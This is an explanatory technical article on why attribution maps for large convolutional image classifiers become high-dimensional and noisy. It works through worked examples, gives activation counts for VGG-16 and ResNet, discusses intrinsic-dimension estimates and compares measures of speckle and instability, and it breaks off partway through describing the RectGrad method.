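# Feature explosion and noisy attributions in large convolutional networks

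## How a convolutional network produces features, and what an attribution is

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and computes a score for each possible label, such as "fireboat" or "song sparrow". It computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces a new set of numbers. To find out why a network gave an image a particular label, researchers often use an attribution method, which assigns a share of the label's score to each pixel or to each of the numbers inside the network. A tiny network has only a handful of these shares, but a large network working on a large image can have millions, and a map of them often looks like speckle.

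"Feature explosion" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for this growth in the number of things an explanation must account for. Papers on the problem use other words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A-FMI*, refer to the "redundancy of attribution features". *Less is More* (2024), a paper on explaining bird classifiers, tracks "explanation complexity", meaning the number of maps in one explanation. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) discusses the curse of dimensionality, a slightly different idea in which the space of possible inputs grows exponentially as features are added. The number of features itself grows only by multiplication, though this still causes problems.

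### One image, followed through a small network

An example is a greyscale image of 6 × 6 pixels that is black (0) except for a white (1) vertical stripe down the middle, so every row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

The first step is a convolution. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe it, a small grid of weights (the filter, or kernel) slides across the image, and at each stop the network multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. Let filter A be a 3 × 3 grid whose rows all read −1, 0, 1. It gives a positive number where brightness rises from left to right and a negative one where it falls. The filter fits into four positions across and four down, and every row of its output reads 3, 3, −3, −3. Filter B has the opposite signs, so its rows read −3, −3, 3, 3. (In a real network nobody designs the filters. Training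 sets the weights.)

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The rows become 3, 3, 0, 0 for filter A and 0, 0, 3, 3 for filter B.

Each of these numbers is an activation, the value that one filter computes at one position for one image. The grid of activations that one filter produces is called a channel, or feature map. This layer has two 4 × 4 channels, so it has 32 activations. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and deeper layers receive all the channels of the layer before. A filter therefore has a separate grid of weights for each incoming channel, and the network adds the results into a single new channel.

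The third step is downsampling, which shrinks the height and width. Max pooling cuts each channel into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps the largest value in each. Channel A shrinks to two rows of 3, 0 and channel B to two rows of 0, 3, which leaves eight activations. The other common way is to move the filter more than one pixel at a time. The length of the step is the stride, and a stride of two gives the same result as stopping everywhere and keeping every other output. Dumoulin and Visin give one formula for the output width of a convolution:

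o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

Here i is the input width, k the filter width, s the stride, and p the number of zeros added at each edge. The brackets mean rounding down. For the first step above, (6 − 3)/1 + 1 = 4. The added zeros, called padding, counter the loss of pixels at the borders. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5 × 5 filters without padding cut a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200, a loss of 30% of its area.

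The eight activations, written as one list, form the layer's feature vector, whose length is height × width × channels. Before classifying, many networks average each channel over all its positions, a step called global average pooling, which leaves one entry per channel. Here that gives (1.5, 1.5). The classifier, a final linear layer, then multiplies the entries by a set of weights for each label and sums them. If the weights for "stripe" are 2 and 1, the score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 4.5. Averaging discards information about position. A black stripe on a white background swaps the two channels' patterns but produces the same averages, so it also scores 4.5.

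A function called softmax then turns all the labels' scores into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score to search for images that best represent a class, because a label's probability can rise just from the other labels' scores falling. The same applies to attribution, so "score" below means the raw score.

The receptive field of an activation is the patch of the image that can influence it. In the stripe network it is 3 × 3 pixels after the convolution and 4 × 4 after pooling. Stacking layers widens it, and three 3 × 3 convolutions give 7 × 7 pixels, as *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) notes. That figure is an upper bound. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical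 patch, since influence falls off quickly from the centre, roughly along a bell curve.

### Four things that go by the name of "feature"

The literature uses "feature" for at least four different objects, and a count of features means little until one knows which.

- A pixel is a feature of the input. The stripe image has 36.
- A single activation is a feature at one position. The stripe network has eight after pooling.
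- A whole channel is a feature regardless of position. The stripe network has two.
- A concept direction is a weighted combination of channels that an explanation treats as one feature. Adding channels A and B gives a detector of vertical edges that ignores which side is bright.

A real network has the same four objects in larger numbers. *Less is More* uses ResNet-34, a 34-layer classifier, on images of 448 × 448 pixels. The network's last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 × 14, or about 100,000 activations.

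Channels are already few, but they rarely match anything a person would name, which is the case for adding concept directions. In *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, the physicists Spielman and Zwolak (2026) describe this mismatch as a drawback of the method. They write that in a trained network, typically no single filter matches one human-meaningful concept, and the evidence for a decision is spread over many channels and layers.

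### Splitting a score among three pixels

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a given input as a list of numbers, one per input feature. Each number is that feature's contribution to the network's output, relative to a baseline input. The baseline represents the absence of signal, and for images they use an all-black picture. Arranging the numbers in the shape of the image gives an attribution map, also called a saliency map.

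The definition leaves "contribution" undefined. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many lists of scores would fit. Every method therefore needs a further rule to choose one.

A linear model with three pixels shows how the common rules work:

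S = 4x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 0.3

Suppose the three pixels have brightness 0.1, 0.9 and 0.15. The score is 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.3. A black image scores 0.3, so the three pixels together add 1.0.

The simplest rule is the plain gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as pixel i changes. Here the gradient equals the weights, 4, 1 and −2. Simonyan and colleagues proposed this rule for deep networks. They reasoned that weights show importance in a linear model, and that any network behaves almost linearly near a given image, with the gradient as the weights. They then took the gradient's absolute value and, for colour images, kept the largest of each pixel's three values. Computing the gradient takes a single backward pass, in which it passes through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive, and through max pooling only to the position that held the maximum.

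By this rule pixel 1 comes first. Yet pixel 1 is nearly black, and blackening it completely would cost the score only 0.4. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value corrects for that:

gradient × input = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

The results are 0.4, 0.9 and −0.3, so pixel 2 now has the largest value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. In a linear model the estimate is exact, so blackening pixel 2 lowers the score by 0.9, from 1.3 to 0.4.

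Both rankings are valid. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. An investor puts $100,000 into one that returns $1.05 per dollar and $1,000 into another that returns $10 per dollar. The second is far better for the next dollar, but the first produced $105,000 of the $115,000 total. They call the return per dollar a local measure and the share of the total a global one, and argue that an explanation usually calls for the global measure.

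Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, takes the baseline seriously. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far the pixel has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so using a black baseline doesn't change the attributions. A mid-grey baseline, with every pixel at 0.5, gives quite different attributions.

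| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | |
| Gradient | 4 | 1 | −2 | |
| Gradient × input | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients, grey baseline | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The attributions for pixels 1 and 3 have switched sign, although the model and the image are the same. Pixel 1 is at a position where brightness raises the score, and it is slightly brighter than black but much darker than grey. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. In practice, this advice is enough to pick a baseline for many image networks, but the baseline is still a choice.

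### What completeness guarantees

The sums in the last two rows are no accident. The grey image scores 1.8, and 1.3 − 1.8 = −0.5. Integrated gradients always satisfies this property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

The integrated gradients scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image. Gradient × input has this property in the linear example but loses it when the network is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so both the gradient and gradient × input assign zero to the only variable. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and multiplies that average of ½ by the distance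 of 2 to get the correct total of 1.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up and taking more steps if they do not.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, the smaller value. The Shapley–Shubik method, a rule from economics for sharing costs, gives each variable half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients follows a straight path from baseline to image, but *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates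 the result that any other path also satisfies completeness and puts only the equal treatment of interchangeable features at risk. The original paper argued that integrated gradients was uniquely justified among such methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of conditions that do single the method out.

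In the three-pixel model, the attributions also add up for any group of pixels. Blackening pixels 1 and 3 together, for example, lowers the score by 0.1, which is 0.4 − 0.3. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, have this property for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all agree. Even a perfectly computed attribution is therefore a partial account of a real network, because one number per feature is too little to record how features act in combination.

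### From three features to a million

These formulas can attribute the score to the activations of any layer, not only to pixels, if the rest of the network is treated as the function. In the stripe network, gradient × input at the pooled layer gives 1.5 to each of the two non-zero activations in channel A, 0.75 to each of the two in channel B, and zero to the other four. The sums are 3 for channel A and 1.5 for channel B, for a total of 4.5. Integrated gradients from a black image, which scores zero here, would divide the same 4.5 among 36 pixels. The choice of features changes how many parts the score is divided into, but not the total.

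Because attributions share a fixed total, a feature also looks less important when other features contribute to the same output. Shrikumar and colleagues describe an output that saturates, meaning that it stops rising once its input is large. When x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, their method DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a baseline, gives x₁ an attribution of 0.5. Raising x₂ to 100 barely changes the output but reduces x₁'s attribution to 0.25, even though the value and weight of x₁ are unchanged. With a thousand such inputs, each would get 0.0005.

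With three pixels, a reader can check every score by blackening pixels one at a time and in groups. That check would be useful for a large network, but it is out of reach when there are a million features. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tried often got even the sign of a contribution wrong, and that the maps looked noisy.

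## How many features there are: image size, depth and width

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built the classifier VGG-16 from nearly identical parts, which makes its features easy to count. It has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, where every output has its own weight for every input. All the convolutions use 3 × 3 filters, a stride of 1 and one pixel of padding on each side. For an image 224 pixels wide, the formula for output width gives (224 + 2 − 3)/1 + 1 = 224, so the convolutions preserve the width. Only the five max-pooling layers shrink the maps. Dumoulin and Visin use the same formula for pooling, without padding. A 2 × 2 window with a stride of 2 therefore reduces the width from 224 to (224 − 2)/2 + 1 = 112.

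The count for a layer is the length of its feature vector, D = H × W × C (height, width and channels). VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters, so it has 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 activations. The colour image going in has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which means that a single layer multiplies the count by 21. The rest of the network looks like this (each convolution's output counts once, whether before or after its ReLU):

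| VGG-16 | Map at 224 × 224 | Channels | Activations per layer, 224 × 224 image | Activations per layer, 448 × 448 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (2 layers) | 224 × 224 | 64 | 3,211,264 | 12,845,056 |
| Block 2 (2 layers) | 112 × 112 | 128 | 1,605,632 | 6,422,528 |
| Block 3 (3 layers) | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 | 3,211,264 |
| Block 4 (3 layers) | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 | 1,605,632 |
| Block 5 (3 layers) | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | 401,408 |
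| After the last pooling | 7 × 7 | 512 | 25,088 | 100,352 |
| Sum over the 13 convolutional layers | | 4,224 | 13,547,520 | 54,190,080 |

### What a larger image does

A convolutional filter can be applied to images of any size. On a larger image it covers more positions, and each position adds one activation per channel. Doubling the side of the image doubles the height and width of every map, so every count in the table quadruples.

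The number of activations is therefore proportional to the number of pixels. VGG-16 has 64 activations per pixel in each layer of its first block, 2 per pixel in each layer of its last, and 270 per pixel over all 13 convolutional layers. A 12-megapixel photograph would produce more than three billion activations if it were not shrunk first. The proportionality is exact only when the sizes divide evenly, because the formula rounds down. In one of Dumoulin and Visin's examples, a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding produces an output of width 3 whether the input has width 5 or 6.

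Fully connected layers, unlike convolutional ones, require an input of a fixed size. To run their network on larger images, Simonyan and Zisserman converted these layers to convolutions, the first with 7 × 7 filters, and averaged the resulting map of class scores. At 448 × 448 the last pooling layer gives a 14 × 14 map, where a 7 × 7 filter without padding fits at 8 × 8 positions instead of one. Each of the two hidden fully connected layers then grows from 4,096 activations to 262,144, a factor of 64, compared with four for the convolutional layers. The number of weights stays at 138 million, so a model's parameter count is a poor guide to how many activations an explanation of one image has to cover.

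ResNet-50 is a 50-layer classifier from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its layers come in small blocks, and a shortcut adds each block's input to its output. It shrinks the image sooner than VGG-16 does and ends in global average pooling:

| ResNet-50, output of | Map at 224 × 224 | Channels | Activations, 224 × 224 image | Activations, 448 × 448 image |
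|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 | 3,211,264 |
| First stage of blocks | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 | 3,211,264 |
| Second stage | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 | 1,605,632 |
| Third stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 | 802,816 |
| Fourth stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 | 401,408 |
| Global average pooling | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Only the pooled layer stays the same size when the image grows.

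### Whether the number grows with depth

It is easy to come away from descriptions of these networks with the idea that dimensionality grows with depth. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes that the number of features commonly grows in spatially smaller layers, and this is correct if "features" means channels, as it does there. The number of activations in a layer mostly goes the other way. If a step multiplies the channels by c and has a stride of s, then

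D(after) / D(before) = c / s²

because the stride shortens both the height and the width. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50 the channels usually double where the stride is 2, so the ratio is 2/4 and the layer total halves. Between VGG-16's last two blocks the channels stay at 512, and the total drops to a quarter.

As a design rule, He et al. double the number of filters when the map's side halves, so that each layer takes about as long to compute as the one before. A 3 × 3 convolution needs 9 × H × W × C(in) × C(out) multiplications, which is about 116 million both for 64 channels in and out on a 56 × 56 map and for 128 channels in and out on a 28 × 28 map. The number of multiplications depends on both the input and output channel counts, while the number of activations depends only on the output count, so keeping the multiplications constant halves the activations at each such step. Keeping the activations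 constant instead would take four times the channels, and each layer would then need four times as many multiplications.

The claim is still true in several senses. The number of channels rises from 3 in the image to 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. The number of paths from a pixel to the score also rises with depth, since every layer multiplies the number of paths through the layers before it.

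The total over all layers grows as a network gets deeper, because each new layer adds its own activations. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are deeper versions of ResNet-50 that repeat its blocks more often but keep the same map sizes and channel counts at the end of every stage. Excluding those on the shortcuts, the convolutions output about 9.1 million activations in ResNet-50, 14.2 million in ResNet-101 and 20.5 million in ResNet-152. Tripling the depth roughly doubles the total, because the extra layers are in the middle stages, where the maps are already small. VGG-16 has a third of the layers of ResNet-50 but more activations, so how early a network shrinks its maps matters at least as much as its depth.

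Layers can also grow when a network adds channels without shrinking the map. In DenseNet-121, where each layer appends its channels to those it receives, the first block starts with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 map and ends with 256, so the number of features rises from 200,704 to 802,816. In ResNet-50, each block in the first stage reduces the data to 64 channels and then expands it to 256, so the number of features alternates between the same two values. The table above lists only the higher one.

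Which count matters depends on what the explanation adds up. In VGG-16, the last two blocks have 73% of the channels but only 11% of the activations. FullGrad, an attribution method, makes a separate map for every channel in every layer, rescales each map and sums them all. Grabska-Barwińska points out that this gives too much weight to the coarse maps from late layers, because there are more of them. Her alternative adds up the channels within each layer before rescaling, so each layer contributes one map.

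### How many directions the activations really vary in

The counts so far are nominal, meaning that they give the length of the feature vector. The activations may vary in far fewer ways. The intrinsic dimension of a set of images, or of the activations they produce, is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe it without losing much information. For example, the frames of a video of a mug on a turntable have an intrinsic dimension of one, because the mug's angle is enough to describe each frame, even though nearly every pixel changes.

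Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from distances. Each image becomes a point whose coordinates are the activations of one layer. For each point they took the distance to its nearest neighbour and to its second nearest, and divided the second by the first. If the points lie on a surface of dimension d, the ratio μ follows the density

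f(μ) = d · μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1

and the best-fitting d for N points is N / Σ ln μᵢ. The idea is that in many dimensions there is so much more room slightly further out that the second neighbour is hardly more distant than the first. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.007 in 100. Large estimates therefore rest on very small differences, and the method tends to come out too low. Ansuini and colleagues treat anything above about 20 as a lower bound.

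Even so, the two kinds of dimension differ enormously. Ansuini and colleagues adapted a VGG-16 to 1,440 computer-generated pictures of 40 objects. After its fourth pooling layer, which has 100,352 activations, the estimated dimension was about 19. They also measured 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using about 500 images at a time from a single category. The estimates rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet families, they peaked between 100 and 120, about 20–40% of the way through the network. For the last hidden layer, where the nominal dimension is between 512 and 4,096, estimates based on about 2,000 images from all categories ranged from 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier.

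Layer size does not seem to drive this pattern. In VGG-16, the estimate kept rising after the layers started to shrink, and the profile was nearly flat when random weights replaced the trained ones.

The early rise is puzzling because the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove this from the fact that convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and normalisation can each stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a function can't spread a line out into a surface, though it can do the reverse. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that each ReLU raised the measured dimension by a factor of 1.16 ± 0.19. By the same proof, that increase must come from the way of measuring, and the stated range includes 1, which would mean no increase.

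The early layers probably even out the variation between images, which raises the estimated dimension. Ansuini and colleagues took images of handwritten digits and added a random amount of brightness to each one, the same amount for all its pixels. This gave the images an extra way to differ, but the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3 because the differences in brightness outweighed all the others. A network trained on these images then showed the early rise, which it had not shown on the ordinary digits. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains that a set of points stretched far enough along one coordinate will measure as one-dimensional, and that a network that undoes the stretching will appear to add dimensions. On that paper's own synthetic data, however, the measured dimension fell steadily with depth. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates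 rise and fall together with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions.

The estimates are also uncertain in the early layers. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, measured AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets again and found the same rise and fall. For AlexNet, the nearest-neighbour estimate rose from 30 at the input to 69 after the first pooling layer, then fell to 17 at the output. They then compared the distances and angles between neighbouring points with those in simulated data of known dimension, using two versions of the method. The first used the typical angle as measured, while the second aligned it with the simulation and compared only the spread. After VGG-16's second pooling layer, the first version gave 18 and the second gave 197, but at the output they gave 18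 and 20.

The typical angle gives a poor estimate of dimension when some images produce larger activations overall than others. In a simulation of this effect with a true dimension of 70, the first version gave 17 and the second 61. This supports the higher figure for VGG-16 too, although nobody knows the true value there. Even 197 is only about one two-thousandth of that layer's 401,408 activations, so the intrinsic dimension is still far below the nominal dimension after any of these corrections.

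This means that activations are highly redundant, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to shorten an explanation, but it doesn't mean that 20 well-chosen combinations of them would be enough. Principal component analysis, which looks for fixed weighted combinations of activations, needed about 200 combinations to cover 90% of the variance in VGG-16's last hidden layer, where the nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension was 18. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the activations lie on a curved surface, which extends in more straight directions than it has dimensions. Intrinsic dimension also describes a whole set of images, whereas an attribution concerns one image and has a score for every activation unless someone reduces the features first.

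### An early complaint about too many features

The nominal dimension caused a storage problem for Alain and Bengio (2016) in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. To find out how easily the correct label could be read from each layer of a network, they trained a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, on that layer's activations, without changing the network. With the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a probe needs 1,000 weights for every activation. They remarked that the first few layers of Inception v3 have "a few million features" and that a single probe could take up several gigabytes, more than all the weights of the network itself.

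The largest of those early layers has about 1.4 million activations at the standard image size (147 × 147 × 64), so "a few million" describes the first layers combined better than any single layer. The storage figure is still about right, since 1.4 billion weights at four bytes each take up 5.5 gigabytes. The number of features was also a worry because a probe with that many can memorise the labels of its training images, which makes its accuracy meaningless.

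Alain and Bengio suggested three remedies:

- Keep a random subset of the features, the same ones for every image.
- Learn a projection that combines the features into fewer. They thought this was probably a worse idea than it sounds, because the projection needs its own weights. Reducing 1.4 million features to 1,000 takes as many weights as the probe it was meant to replace.
- Pool each channel over its height and width, as global average pooling does.

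They used pooling on ResNet-50, and the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The later probes also had more features, 2,048 against 256, which could explain some of the improvement, but not most of it. The error fell from 77% to 51% over the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, and it rose slightly, from 76% to 77%, when the channels doubled from 512 to 1,024.

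On Inception v3, Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random features for each probe. Of the 17 places they probed, 13 had more than 100,000 features. One had 426,320, so its probe used about 0.2% of them, while the probe on a layer with 4,000 used a quarter. They acknowledged that this gave the smaller layers an unfair advantage and found no simple way to correct for it.

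## What counts as noise in an attribution

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of attributions one by one, so researchers usually look at them as a picture, and they often call the picture noisy. The word covers at least five different problems. Each can occur without the others, as some small examples show:

- Speckle means that neighbouring pixels have very different scores, so the map looks like static. A linear model whose weights alternate between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel has a speckled gradient map, but the map is the same for every image and correct for every pixel.
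- Instability is a large change in the scores after a tiny change in the image. Take a score that equals the brighter of two pixels, max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 0.500 and x₂ = 0.501. The gradient is 0 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. Brightening the first pixel by 0.002 swaps them, and both maps are correct.
- Training variation is a difference between the maps of networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. If two pixels are always equal in the training images, one network may learn to use the first and another the second. Each network's map is clean and accurate.
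- Sampling error arises when a method estimates attributions from random samples. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. For max(x₁, x₂) with two equal pixels, the exact average is ½ for each, but ten copies may give 0.7 and 0.3 in one run and 0.4 and 0.6 in the next.
- Misplaced credit is a score for a feature that the decision does not depend on. A program that traced the outlines in an image and ignored the network would produce crisp, stable maps, the same for every network, with as much credit for irrelevant outlines as for relevant ones.

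### Measuring speckle

Researchers have mostly judged speckle by eye. When they do quantify how clean a map is, they often measure how concentrated its attribution is, for example with entropy or the Gini coefficient. Entropy is high when the map spreads its attribution evenly over the pixels, and the Gini coefficient is high when a few pixels hold most of it. A clean map would plausibly have low entropy and a high Gini coefficient.

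Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, give a simple argument against treating entropy and the Gini coefficient as measures of noise. Randomly shuffling an attribution map's pixels turns any structure into speckle, but both measures stay the same because the map still contains the same values.

IDGI, a variant of integrated gradients that weights pixels by their squared gradients, had the highest Gini coefficient on five of the six networks that Myana and colleagues tested. But its attributions overlapped least with the object in the image on all six, because it concentrated them on a few isolated pixels.

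Myana and colleagues borrow a measure from image processing that does depend on where the values are. It slides a 3 × 3 filter S over the attribution map A, of height H and width W, and averages the squared results:

σ² = Σ (A ∗ S)² / (36 (H − 2)(W − 2))

The rows of S are (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1). The filter gives zero wherever the map is flat, slopes steadily or changes in only one of the two directions. Its squared weights sum to 36, so if each pixel's noise is independent, dividing the variance of the filter's output by 36 gives the variance of that noise.

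Suppose a map has the value 1 on the vertical stripe of the 6 × 6 example image and 0 elsewhere. Its σ² is 0. Shuffling the map's pixels raises σ² to about 0.23 on average. It also raises total variation, an older measure that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, from 12 to about 27.

This measure still has some problems. It responds to fine detail whether or not the detail is random. A regular checkerboard of zeros and ones gets a σ² of 1.78, about seven times that of a random scatter of the same values. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores. Myana and colleagues report −log₁₀ σ², which they call LINV-C, so that a higher value means a cleaner map. Dividing every score in a map by ten raises LINV-C by 2, although the picture looks the same once the colours are rescaled.

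Myana and colleagues' own method, ERIG, follows the same path as integrated gradients. At each step it divides the change in the network's score among the pixels, using a softmax of their squared gradients. Raising the softmax temperature makes the division more even. On ResNet-101, LINV-C was 6.6 for integrated gradients, 10.1 for SmoothGrad and 16.8 for ERIG. LINV-C kept improving as the temperature rose, but overlap with the object peaked at a moderate temperature. A completely uniform map would have no measurable noise but also no information. Myana and colleagues therefore advise using LINV-C only alongside tests of faithfulness and localisation.

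### Instability and sampling error

To measure instability, researchers change the image slightly and compare the two maps. Maximum sensitivity (MS) is the largest distance between them over all changes up to a size r:

MS(x, r) = max ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖, over images x′ within r of x

Relative input stability (RIS) divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change it. Myana and colleagues estimated both MS and RIS from 50 random changes per image. On ResNet-101, ERIG was about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients by MS but only 28 times as stable by RIS, so much of the larger figure comes from ERIG's small scores. Scale probably also explains why LINV-C agreed closely with MS (a rank correlation of 0.91) but much less with RIS (0.52).

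Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient at a single pixel as they moved from a photograph to a copy with added noise too faint for a person to see. The gradient fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. They suggested that much of the speckle in gradient maps consists of such "essentially meaningless local variations", since nothing in ordinary training makes the gradient vary smoothly.

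Comparing attribution maps pixel by pixel can also exaggerate how much they differ. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on networks that forecast the weather, reports that small changes to the input shift the pattern of attributions sideways. If a bright spot moves by one pixel, a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts two changes, one where the spot was and one where it is now.

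Sampling error is easier to deal with. Rerunning the method with new random samples shows how large the error is, and the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. In the two-pixel example, the typical error is 0.16 with ten noisy copies and 0.07 with 50. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies.

Taking more samples only brings the estimate closer to the quantity the method is estimating. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes SmoothGrad as a random estimate of the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. If that smoothed network is sensitive to an irrelevant region, averaging a million samples will only measure the sensitivity more precisely.

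The spread between samples is sometimes informative rather than an error. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also considers averages over copies of an image with altered colours or lighting. How much the maps differ across these copies is evidence of whether the network relies on shapes or on incidental colour.

### Whether the speckle is true

Smilkov and colleagues also raised the possibility that speckle is accurate, and that pixels scattered seemingly at random across the image really are central to the network's decision. If so, cleaning up the map would remove true information.

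Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. They replaced the upper-left 10 × 10 pixels of every training image with the same patch of random values and trained a network with four convolutional layers. Because the patch was identical in every image, it couldn't help the network tell the classes apart. The network reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.6% for one trained on the original images. Its gradient maps were still nonzero inside the patch, including at pixels where the first layer's filters covered only the patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, but add that this doesn't make all speckle irrelevant.

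Whether the map is "untruthful" depends on whether it is meant to show which pixels carry information about the label or which pixels affect the network's score. The patch never varied during training, so nothing in training would have taught the network to ignore it. If changing the patch would change the score, a nonzero gradient there is correct. The experiment refutes the claim that every highlighted pixel carries information about the label, but it leaves open whether the gradient describes the network accurately.

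On this reading, methods that measure a region's total contribution should assign the patch less attribution than the gradient does. DeepLIFT did assign it very little. Integrated gradients, which also compares the image with a baseline, still assigned it a noticeable amount, so the difference between sensitivity and contribution is probably not the whole explanation.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a dataset in which the position of the uninformative region varies between images. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the label, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which carries no information about the label.

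In a standard ResNet-18, the gradient highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient marks where the digit appears in other images as well as where it appears in this one. They proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the task with a very wide one-hidden-layer network. The network needs this sensitivity because the digit can appear in either position, but it would mislead anyone who read the map as a list of the evidence in this image.

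Shah and colleagues also trained networks to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the image. The gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit. Sensitivity to the useless block is therefore a property that networks acquire through standard training. The task doesn't require it, and the gradient method doesn't automatically create it.

### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLU

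The gradient passes back only through ReLUs whose input was positive, so a pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if a chain of positive units, at least one per layer, connects it to the score. Starting from this, Kim and colleagues hypothesize that maps are speckled because the network fails to filter out irrelevant features.

To support this, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images and blanked out activations in random order, either on the object or on the background. Blanking the object reduced the predicted class's lead over the runner-up more than blanking the background did, so the background mattered less to the prediction. Yet the filters seemed to respond to the background about as readily as to the object. They judged this by eye and left measuring it to future work, which makes it the weaker part of their case.

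Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, does the filtering during the backward pass. Let a be the activation of unit i in layer l, and let R be the gradient that reaches it from the layer above. The ordinary rule is

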